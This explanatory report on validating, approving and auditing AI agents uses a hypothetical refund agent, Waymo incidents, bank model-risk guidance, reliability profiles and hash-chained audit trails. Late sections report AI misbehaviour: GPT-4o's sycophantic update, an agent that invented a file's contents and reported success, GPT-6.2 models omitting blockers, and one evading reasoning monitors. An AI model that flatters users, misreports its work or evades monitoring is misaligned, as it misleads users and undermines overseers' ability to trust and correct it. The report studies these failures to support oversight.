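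A factor of ten is a wide margin for a retailer, since it is the difference between ten false promises a month and 100. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier than judging whether a whole answer is useful. The largest forecasts went only three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The later study *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, but it extrapolated only a short way, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict results for the other 70%.

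Jones and colleagues assume that test messages and real messages come from the same distribution, which the rule of three also requires. People who want to misuse a system will break this assumption by changing their messages when the first ones fail. The testers also have to name the unwanted behaviour before they can measure its probability. For example, a retailer that has never thought of an agent splitting a £240 refund into three payments will not forecast how likely that is.

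### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more evidence than a retailer could collect. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Yet on November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. Six days later, after another car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

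Both facts can be true because they concern different events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. Even hundreds of such incidents without injuries would not have changed the injury rate.

That doesn't make them harmless. With 11 incidents, the approximation 3/*n* is too rough, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/11), gives an upper limit of 24%. Eleven incidents without an injury are therefore compatible with an injury in almost one of every four. The limit should be higher still, because the incidents were not independent. If one car fails to recognise a closure, the next car probably will too. Three of the incidents happened on the same day in November, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes an earlier recall notice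 that lists five on one day in April.

An average over 270 million miles also depends mostly on common conditions. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and few of those trips can have encountered a construction closure. Averages can also hide differences between cities. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. But according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), in Phoenix the crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers, while in San Francisco it was only 35% lower.

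Waymo had also changed its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on earlier versions. After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo paused its freeway service, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. The autumn closures in effect tested those corrections, and the cars failed the test.

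The mileage is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the roads they had driven, but weak evidence about how a new version handles freeway closures. Waymo's response fit this distinction fairly well. It had no finished fix for the closed lanes, so it stopped the cars from using freeways without a driver but let them continue to carry passengers on city streets.

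### Limiting harm when tests cannot limit frequency

The limits of affordable testing do not by themselves rule out letting an AI system act on its own, since airliners fly under the same limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation authority's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also have to rely on a design in which one failed part does not bring down the aircraft.

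Deployers can do something similar, because risk depends on how serious failures are as well as how often they happen. Suppose the refund tool's code limits the agent to paying £100 per order, and 300 clean tests cannot rule out 100 wrong decisions a month. If all 100 were wrongful payments of £100, the retailer would lose £10,000 that month, which it may be willing to accept.

This figure still relies on the tests, but a limit on the daily total does not. If the agent's genuine refunds come to about £12,000 a day, the retailer could have the payment software stop at £20,000. If an update then made the agent approve every request, the retailer could lose at most £20,000 a day until someone intervened. This holds even if the tests were unrepresentative or the failures all happened at once. The retailer must still check that the limit works, but the limit is a few lines of ordinary code, which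 a programmer can read and test at exactly £20,000 and at one penny more.

The retailer can guard against wrongful refusals, which payment limits cannot prevent, by changing the agent's permissions so that it can approve refunds but must pass every proposed refusal to an employee. The agent could still make the same mistake as often as before, but an employee would look at each case before a customer was refused. Checking every refusal would cost about £1,000 a month and would work only as well as the employee did it.

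Other harms are harder to cap. A limit of 100 emails a day would not stop an agent from revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner, because a single email is enough. The retailer could stop the agent from seeing addresses, but then the agent could not tell a customer where a parcel went. For a task like that, the retailer must rely on its tests, pay someone to approve each message, or not give the agent the task.

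## How organisations validate and approve AI systems

Someone has to decide whether a system may go into service, even though no practical test can rule out every serious mistake. Well-run organisations follow a fairly standard routine. The team writes down what the system is for and what it must not do, then collects test cases with known correct answers. Before anyone sees the test results, managers set the standard the system must meet. People who did not build the system look for weaknesses. If it passes, a named manager approves it, usually for release to a few users or for use under close supervision. The team tests it again after any important change.

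### Model validation in banks

Banks have one of the oldest routines for validating and approving models, because they have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. It dealt with the risk that a model is wrong, or that someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

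Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's flaws and get them fixed. These reviewers need enough expertise to spot a problem and enough independence to report it. They also need influence, since a junior analyst who reports to the model's designer may find a serious flaw but fail to get it fixed.

The regulators divided validation into three parts. Reviewers first assess whether the model's design and assumptions make sense for its purpose (conceptual soundness). They then monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis). If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, outcomes analysis would reveal the gap, and a review of the assumptions might explain it. Banks were also supposed to keep an inventory of their models, review each one at least once a year, and apply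 the same principles to models they bought.

Much of this would suit the refund agent, but reviewing its assumptions and carrying out outcomes analysis would be harder. A reviewer can question the assumptions in a loan formula with twelve inputs, but not those in a model with billions of parameters. A loan default eventually shows up in the bank's accounts, whereas a wrongly refused refund may never come to light.

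### The 2026 guidance and the gap it left

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less demanding for many banks. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer calls for a review at least once a year, and how often a bank validates a model now depends on the model and its use. In urgent cases, a bank may start using a model before validation is complete if it tells the people concerned about the model's limits and considers extra controls. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

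A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's formula for predicting defaults is therefore covered, but an agent that drafts a credit assessment or makes a payment is not. Banks must still choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through their general risk management. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has left banks without knowing what supervisors expect. Novelty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that may soon be out of date, but it seems a weaker reason to leave out broad principles such as independent review, which do not depend on how a system works.

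The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies would ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that regulators had already begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

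The OCC (2026) followed on November 4 with a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for it. The OCC suggests a bank can classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets it decide and how closely people supervise it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

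Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a routine much like the older one. Before releasing a system and after a material change, a bank may document the system's purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the system's nondeterminism and its reliance on models that an outside company keeps updating. The OCC says the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank can use it to anticipate what an examiner might ask but not to determine which answers would be good enough.

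### The Agent Reliability Profile

A working draft from September 2026 by Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller at the OCC, and colleagues is more specific. They propose that an organisation should make one testable claim about each agent it deploys, which is that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. A document called an Agent Reliability Profile records the claim and the evidence for it.

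The boundary has four parts: how much the agent does on its own, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The approach comes partly from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. Any part of the claim can be false. For example, if a bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's login also lets it edit records, the claim about its actions is false.

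Autonomy has five tiers, from T0 to T4. A T0 system can only provide information or suggestions. A T1 system helps with single actions that a person starts. A T2 agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or when a defined trigger occurs. A T4 agent works without approval inside limits that software enforces, and must be able to stop safely when it cannot continue.

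An agent's tier depends on what people do as well as on the settings. If approval logs show reviewers accepting everything within seconds, an agent that is officially at T2 is really at T3. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking for this with habituation tests, in which a tester adds deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch.

Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data (A1) to creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12). The draft also lists 55 possible controls, such as spending caps and approval gates. For some results, an organisation sets a minimum that the agent must meet however good its average performance is.

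The evidence has three levels. For a Level 1 Profile, the organisation compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. Level 2 requires the organisation to test the agent in its own environment, and Level 3 requires a qualified outsider to run those tests. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the level of the whole Profile. An organisation therefore cannot claim Level 3 for the whole Profile if only its spending caps have been independently tested.

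A Profile expires after a fixed period, or sooner if one of the changes it lists occurs. The period is one month in both of the draft's detailed examples, a coding agent and an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime.

### A Profile for the refund agent

Hsu and colleagues wrote for the financial sector but think the method could work elsewhere, if experts in each field define the settings. Suppose the retailer has adopted the coded payment limits and sends every proposed refusal to an employee. Its Profile might look like this:

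| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The vendor's product, with the model version, instructions, tools and permissions in force on October 1; the head of customer service is the owner |
| Autonomy | T3: the agent handles ordinary requests alone and passes larger claims, unclear cases and proposed refusals to an employee |
| Setting | Requests in English about online orders delivered in the UK; gift-card orders and orders paid for with two cards are excluded |
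| Permitted actions | Read orders and policy, write case notes, refund the original card, tell the customer about a payment, recommend a refusal |
| Prohibited actions | Refuse a claim, pay a different account, edit orders or addresses, change permissions, create other agents |
| Controls | Coded limits of £100 per order and £20,000 per day; employee approval of refusals; a log of every tool call; a way to stop the agent |
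| Floors | No payment above a limit; no refusal without approval; the right decision in every test of the holiday extension |
| Void if | The model, instructions, tools or returns policy change, someone removes a control, or one month passes |

To write this down, the managers would have to settle questions they might have left open, such as who owns the agent and what it should do with gift cards. They could produce a Level 1 Profile with fairly little effort. For Level 2, testers would have to try to prove the claim false. For example, they could request £100.01, try to get £240 in three payments, and send a gift-card order to see whether the agent passes it on.

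The retailer needs a separate test of how well its staff review refusals. If an employee takes three seconds to accept each of the 2,000 refusals the agent proposes a month, she is effectively letting the agent refuse customers. The retailer could plant 20 wrong proposals and count how many she catches. If it relies on the written policy instead, its evidence about autonomy stays at Level 1, and so does the whole Profile, even if an outside firm has tested the payment limits.

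The expiry rule could be inconvenient, because the holiday extension changes the returns policy and so would void the Profile just before the busiest season. A sensible retailer would test the agent on the holiday policy in October and have the new Profile ready. Without the rule, the extension might go live untested, which may be how the refund agent came to refuse a valid January return.

The classes of action fit this agent less well. A £5 refund moves money, which puts it in class A9 with a bank's wire transfers. A refusal involves closing a case and sending a message, which are classes A6 and A7. Wrongly refusing a £90 refund therefore ranks below paying a £5 one, although it harms the customer more. Hsu and colleagues have a separate entry for customer impact, which the retailer should use here.

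A valid Profile also doesn't cover fairness or compliance with consumer law, which Hsu and colleagues leave to other frameworks. The agent could recommend refusals more often for people who write in a second language without breaching any entry in the table. There is no evidence yet that agents with Profiles cause fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question in their draft, and acknowledge that organisations have an incentive to classify their agents favourably.

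### What teams do in practice

Surveys suggest that few teams are close to Level 2. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses but based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use.

Teams mostly make agents reliable by restricting them. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a set sequence of tasks instead of letting them plan freely. Some agents could only read data, while others could make changes that took effect only after passing automatic checks. Several organisations released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there did less harm and an expert was nearby.

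Evaluation was less systematic. Five of the 20 teams had built their own benchmark set, a collection of tasks with expected answers. The other 15 had none and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. Evaluation was difficult partly for practical reasons. Two teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data, and a team working on insurance approvals learned whether its agent had been right only much later, from financial losses or delays for patients.

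In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% reported using human evaluation, 52% reported using another language model as a judge, and 42% reported using fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the answers don't show that 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", which is the survey's most quoted result. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events about agents. The 68% figure comes from 60 answers. Pan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

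In the interviews, two teams divided the work between experts and an automatic judge. A language model scored its confidence in each answer, and the teams sent experts the low-confidence answers along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is the only way to find errors that the judge is confident about.

A smaller survey found even weaker evaluation practices. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI companies connected to one startup accelerator, out of 50 invited. Unstable or inconsistent output was the most common technical problem, reported by 16 companies (59.3%). Seven companies had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test sets with automated evaluation. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

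The companies also had to approve updates, but when asked whether they were confident that a new version was better, 17 of the 27 reported low confidence and two reported none. The seven that were highly confident had established evaluation systems. Startups at one accelerator may be less careful than banks or large retailers, but some sell to such organisations, and nearly 60% of the 27 mainly served business customers. A retailer that buys from such a company should not assume that the vendor has tested an update.

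Lu and colleagues also give deployers a good reason to run their own tests. They built 94 tasks from the work of seven companies and ran several models on them through different commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in one product and 53.5 in another. A buyer who had seen only test results for the model alone could not have known which score to expect.

### Comparing a system with the alternative

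Even a well-tested agent may be worse than what it replaces. Only 39% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues had been compared with people or ordinary software doing the same job. Medicine has a stronger tradition of making this comparison.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women. The women were randomly assigned to have their X-ray images read by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, which was the standard practice. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

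The trial assigned women to the procedures at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. It also tested radiologists and software working together, so its results reflect any tendency of the radiologists to accept the AI's mistakes. The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the AI procedure finds more cancers at screening, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer overall.

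A retailer could run a similar trial in a month. It would randomly send half of its 10,000 requests to the agent and half to employees, then have someone check the decisions without knowing who made them. If the agent made 25 errors and the employees made 50, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The result would apply only to that version of the agent and that month's mix of requests.

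### Testing at a new site

Many American hospitals once used a prediction model from the software company Epic that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Their *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* reported a discrimination score of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The developer had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

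At the alert level studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had sepsis. Staff therefore had many false alarms to investigate and could not safely rule out sepsis when there was no alert.

The study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about sepsis software, and its model was much simpler than today's agents, but it still shows clearly why a vendor's results may not hold at a new site. A hospital could have found the problem by running the model on its own patients for a few months, hiding the alerts from staff, and comparing the scores with later diagnoses. The retailer can similarly have its agent decide real requests without acting on them, while employees continue to handle every case.

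### Loosening supervision in stages

A silent test cannot show how customers or staff will respond to a system, so organisations often move to real use in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved example that began in October. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review decisions afterwards, and later they check only a weekly sample.

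The first change is the biggest because, after the 100th patient, a physician may no longer be able to stop a wrong prescription before the patient uses it. By the rule of three, an error rate of up to 3% would still be possible after 100 patients without an error, and up to 0.6% after 500. Those rates would be alarming for strong drugs. The pilot is reasonable largely because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from an error.

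A retailer that copied this plan should also consider the agent's performance before reducing checks, because reaching the 100th customer shows only that 100 people have used it. The retailer could, for example, require no wrongful refusals among the first 500 requests before it stops checking each one, and return to full checking if a weekly sample contains a serious error. It also needs to decide how to supervise the agent after the vendor replaces the model. Otherwise, a new model introduced during weekly sampling would start with the least supervision and no record of its own.

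### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows that a system can pass a series of checks and still be unfit for release. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

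According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. They released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

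The training had contributed to the problem. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The trial on users had much the same weakness, because it also measured what they liked. Both this trial and the Swedish mammography trial compared two alternatives on real people, but the Swedish researchers counted cancers rather than measuring how satisfied the women were.

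The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Customers would give excellent ratings to an agent that approved every claim, so a retailer that released updates based on those ratings would favour versions that approve too many claims. The retailer would need to measure separately whether decisions were correct, and to let reviewers delay a release when they notice a problem that no test covers. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI similarly said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the test results looked good.

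## What an audit trail records and what it proves

A customer may complain weeks after the refund agent refused her request. By then the vendor may have changed the agent's instructions and the retailer may have edited its policy, so testing the current agent would not show what happened in her case. The managers need a record from the day of the refusal and a reason to believe that nobody has altered it since.

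### Audit trails, logs, model cards and explanations

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system did and who approved what, kept in a way that makes any later change detectable. Most software keeps an ordinary log, which engineers use to find faults. They often delete it after a few weeks, and anyone with administrator access can usually edit it. The retailer's log might show that a new version of the agent went live at 9 a.m. on October 1. An audit trail would also show who approved that version, which tests they relied on, and which kinds of order they approved it for.

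A model card is a short document by a developer describing a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. It covers one version at the time of release and contains nothing about a particular customer. An explanation gives reasons for a decision, whereas an audit trail records the events around it in order. An audit is an examination by a person or firm, perhaps with the trail as evidence, and a company can keep an excellent trail that nobody ever examines.

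In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) accept that a trail can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another. If refusals rose the day after the vendor changed the instructions, the retailer would know to investigate that change first, but it would still have to find out whether the change caused the rise.

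### Technical events and human decisions

Ojewale and colleagues propose a trail that covers the whole life of a language-model system. For the refund agent, it would start with the developer's training data and the tests that supported the model's release. The vendor would add which model it chose, the licence, and each version of its instructions, search index and tool descriptions, along with its test results. At deployment, the trail would record the agent's settings, which customers could use it, and who had the authority to withdraw it. After deployment, the trail would also include regular checks, complaints, incidents and repairs.

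Software teams already record many technical events, but the related decisions tend to stay in emails and meeting notes. Ojewale and colleagues want these decisions in the same trail, and they define three kinds of entry for them. An approval authorises something, such as a release to more customers. A waiver allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed statement of fact, for example that the team has finished its tests. Each entry records the person responsible and their reasons.

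Waivers may be the most useful of these after an error. Suppose the retailer launched its agent in November without testing the holiday extension, because the busy season was about to start. A waiver would show who accepted that risk, why, and when the missing test was due. Without it, the managers might misremember in January who had known about the missing test and who had agreed to launch anyway.

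The proposed system has three parts. Emitters are small pieces of code, attached to existing software, that output a structured entry whenever a relevant event happens. The entries go into an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. An auditor interface lets a reviewer search the store, check that it is intact and export part of it as evidence. All entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so a reviewer can put the vendor's update and the retailer's approval on one timeline. An organisation can also add rules, for example that a deployment cannot be recorded as complete until the trail contains an approval for it.

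Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source audit trail in Python, which shows that a team can add one to common tools with little extra code. They have not shown that organisations with audit trails make fewer errors or correct them sooner, and they list field experiments on this as future work.

### The record of one refused refund

A record of a single decision needs the facts by which Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment, as they stood at that moment, plus the details of the case. For the coat that the agent refused in January, it might look like this:

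| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | January 15, 14:12:07 |
| Model | The developer's dated version, and the identifier returned with the reply |
| Instructions | Vendor's version 14 and retailer's version 6, with the full text of both in storage |
| Customer's message | "I'd like to return a coat I haven't worn" |
| Retrieved policy text | Three passages, including "Returns within 30 days"; the 60-day holiday extension is absent |
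| Settings | Temperature 1; at most 10 steps |
| Tool calls | Order lookup: delivered December 5. Policy search for "unworn coat return": three results. Close case: successful |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £100; refusals without approval |
| Output | Refusal, with the exact text sent to the customer |
| Human approval | None required |
| Owner | Head of customer service, who approved this version on October 1 |

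The coat had arrived 41 days earlier, which was past the 30-day limit but within the extension. The record shows that the extension never reached the model. Suppose the other customer had written that her coat was a Christmas present. Her record might show that the agent searched for "Christmas present return" and that the extension was the first result. An employee could find this difference in minutes by comparing the two records. The conversations alone would show only that the agent politely approved one return and refused the other just as politely.

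Some entries look trivial but matter later. "None required" under human approval shows that the agent acted within its permissions, whereas a blank could mean that someone skipped a required check. Storing the text of the returns policy is safer than storing a link, because the retailer may have rewritten the page by the time anyone investigates, and the link would then show text that the model never received.

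Systems with several agents need a longer record. Hsu and colleagues propose documenting which agents may delegate work to which others, and how credentials pass between them. If a company platform's available tools vary between sessions, they want the platform to keep a permanent record of what the agent could do in each one. Otherwise an investigator might know what an agent did but not what else it could have done.

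### Reconstructing a decision and replaying it

Investigators reconstruct a decision when they work out from stored records what the system received, did and produced. Replaying the decision means running the system again on the same input to see whether it gives the same output. Investigators of ordinary software often do both and can easily treat them as one task.

Because of nondeterminism, sending the same input to an AI agent again may not reproduce its original output. An employee who resends the customer's message may see the agent approve the refund, because the software randomly selects different words or because the server processes the message alongside different requests. She could then wrongly conclude that the customer had misread the first reply. But nondeterminism does not change a record that already exists, so the stored reply is still evidence that the agent refused the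 claim at 14:12 on January 15.

Replay also needs more than a stored message. For each test run, Khatchadourian and Franco kept a manifest with the versions of the operating system and software libraries, a digital fingerprint of the model and the settings. They also recorded the version of the document collection and the source of each retrieved passage, so that a bank could repeat a run months later even if the documents had changed. A bank with these records can attempt a replay, but the developer may have retired the model by then. Even if the model is still available, its outputs may not match the originals, as happened with the largest model in the same study.

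An agent's tools also make replay difficult. If an engineer replayed an approved refund with the payment tool connected, the customer might get the refund twice. The engineer would have to disconnect the tools and supply their original results instead, which the audit trail must have kept.

Engineers can still use repeated runs as an experiment if the same model version is available. They could run the refused request 100 times with the three passages from the record and 100 times with the holiday extension added. If the agent refused 96 times in the first set and three times in the second, the missing passage would very probably be the cause. The audit trail alone could not establish this, but it provides the exact text for the experiment.

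### A hash chain with three entries

The retailer also needs a reason to believe the record, particularly if the vendor keeps it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. Changing even one character of the text almost always changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in order.

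A toy version, easy to calculate by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, here 12.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy search returned a limit of 30 days | 12 × 3 + 30 = 66 | 66 |
| 2 | Order lookup found delivery 41 days ago | 66 × 3 + 41 = 239 | 39 |
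| 3 | Agent refunded £0 | 39 × 3 + 0 = 117 | 17 |

Suppose an employee of the vendor wants to hide the search tool's failure and changes the 30 in the first entry to 60. It would then look as if the model had received the right rule and ignored it. Anyone who checks the chain will calculate 12 × 3 + 60 = 96, which does not match the stored hash of 66. If the employee changes that hash to 96 as well, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because 96 × 3 + 41 gives 29 instead of 39. Removing the second entry would also be detectable, because the third entry's hash depends on it.

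With only 100 possible hashes, a forger could soon find a different entry with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different texts share one. Ojewale and colleagues chose SHA-256 for their software, which recalculates the whole chain and reports the position of the first entry that does not match.

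The chain doesn't stop someone from rewriting everything after the change. The vendor's employee could replace the three hashes with 96, 29 and 87, and the new chain would pass every check. Its final hash would be 87 instead of 17. The retailer could prove that the chain had changed if it had received a copy of the original final hash at the time, but not if the only copy was on the vendor's server.

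Deleting the latest entries works the same way. Without the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain that ends in 39. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain shows whether anyone has truncated it, but this is true only if the checker has another source for the last hash. They also suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service, which would provide that source. How often the vendor shares the latest hash also matters. If it sends the hash to the retailer every midnight, its staff could still rewrite the day's entries before then.

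A chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the logging component crashes for an hour, the entries before and after the gap will still link correctly. The retailer can look for gaps by comparing the trail with a separate source. If its website passed 10,000 requests to the agent in a month and the trail contains 9,940 cases, 60 are missing.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

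A record can also be wrong from the moment the software writes it. The best-known example involves accounting software rather than AI. From 1999, the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

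Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. One of these bugs came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A sub-postmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded four transfers, a total of £32,000, and her branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

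A hash chain would have protected all four of those entries, including the three false ones. Fujitsu sealed its archived files with checksums, which are codes similar to hashes, and described them as a safeguard in its witness statements in prosecutions. The seals were evidence that nobody had changed a file since it entered the archive, but not that the cash had ever existed.

The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. A trail that identified who made each change would have helped here. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each person or organisation should sign its entries with its own cryptographic key, so that nobody else can write in its name. Signatures would not have helped at Dalmellington, where the entries did come from the branch's own terminal.

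Someone could have caught the Dalmellington error by comparing Horizon's record with an independent one, such as the record of how much cash had left the sending branch. Sub-postmasters could rarely do this themselves, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the data. Courts generally presumed that a computer was working properly. Parliament overturned hundreds of sub-postmasters' convictions by law in 2024, about 25 years after Horizon was introduced.

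The refund agent's record has the same weakness. It contains the delivery date from the order database, so if the courier scanned the parcel on the wrong day, the trail will preserve the wrong date. A fair procedure would let the customer see that date and challenge it, perhaps with the courier's own message. It would also treat an intact chain as evidence of what the software recorded and leave open whether the parcel arrived that day.

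### Why an agent's own account is not a record

The managers might try to save time by asking the agent why it refused the refund. The system under investigation would then generate another output that fits the conversation so far, probably saying that it had checked the policy carefully. It could give this answer without consulting any record of what happened on January 15.

An agent's report on its own work can also be wrong immediately after it finishes. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that could not download a file, so it made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. The researchers built 200 tasks in fields such as medicine and law, then obstructed them with broken tools, missing information or requests that the agent could only partly fulfil. Because the obstacles were deliberate, the tests reveal little about how often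 false reports occur in everyday work, but they do cover a common situation, since business tools often fail.

Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of these tests "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so deployers can do something about them. The new models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, so an agent's reports can get worse even when most of its measured behaviour has not.

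The text in which a model works through a problem before answering is not a reliable substitute for a record of what its tools did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this text. The text is worth storing because it may contain clues, but it should be labelled as model output and kept separate from the tool record.

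The most important entries should therefore come from the software that carries out each action. The payment program should record payments, and the search tool should record what it returned. This would expose the invented file, but only if the tools record failures as well as successes. If the trail included "file saved" but left out the failed download before it, every entry would be accurate and the trail would still support the agent's false report.

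### Evidence in other companies' hands

Much of the refund record would come from software that the retailer doesn't run. Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. When companies connect an AI service to their own systems, they often log only the inputs and outputs, not the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the settings or any later processing that changed the result.

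If the retailer had kept only inputs and outputs, it would have the customer's message and the refusal, but not the three policy passages that revealed the fault. The vendor might have deleted those passages or never stored them. Even if the vendor still had them, it would be supplying the evidence in a dispute about its own search tool.

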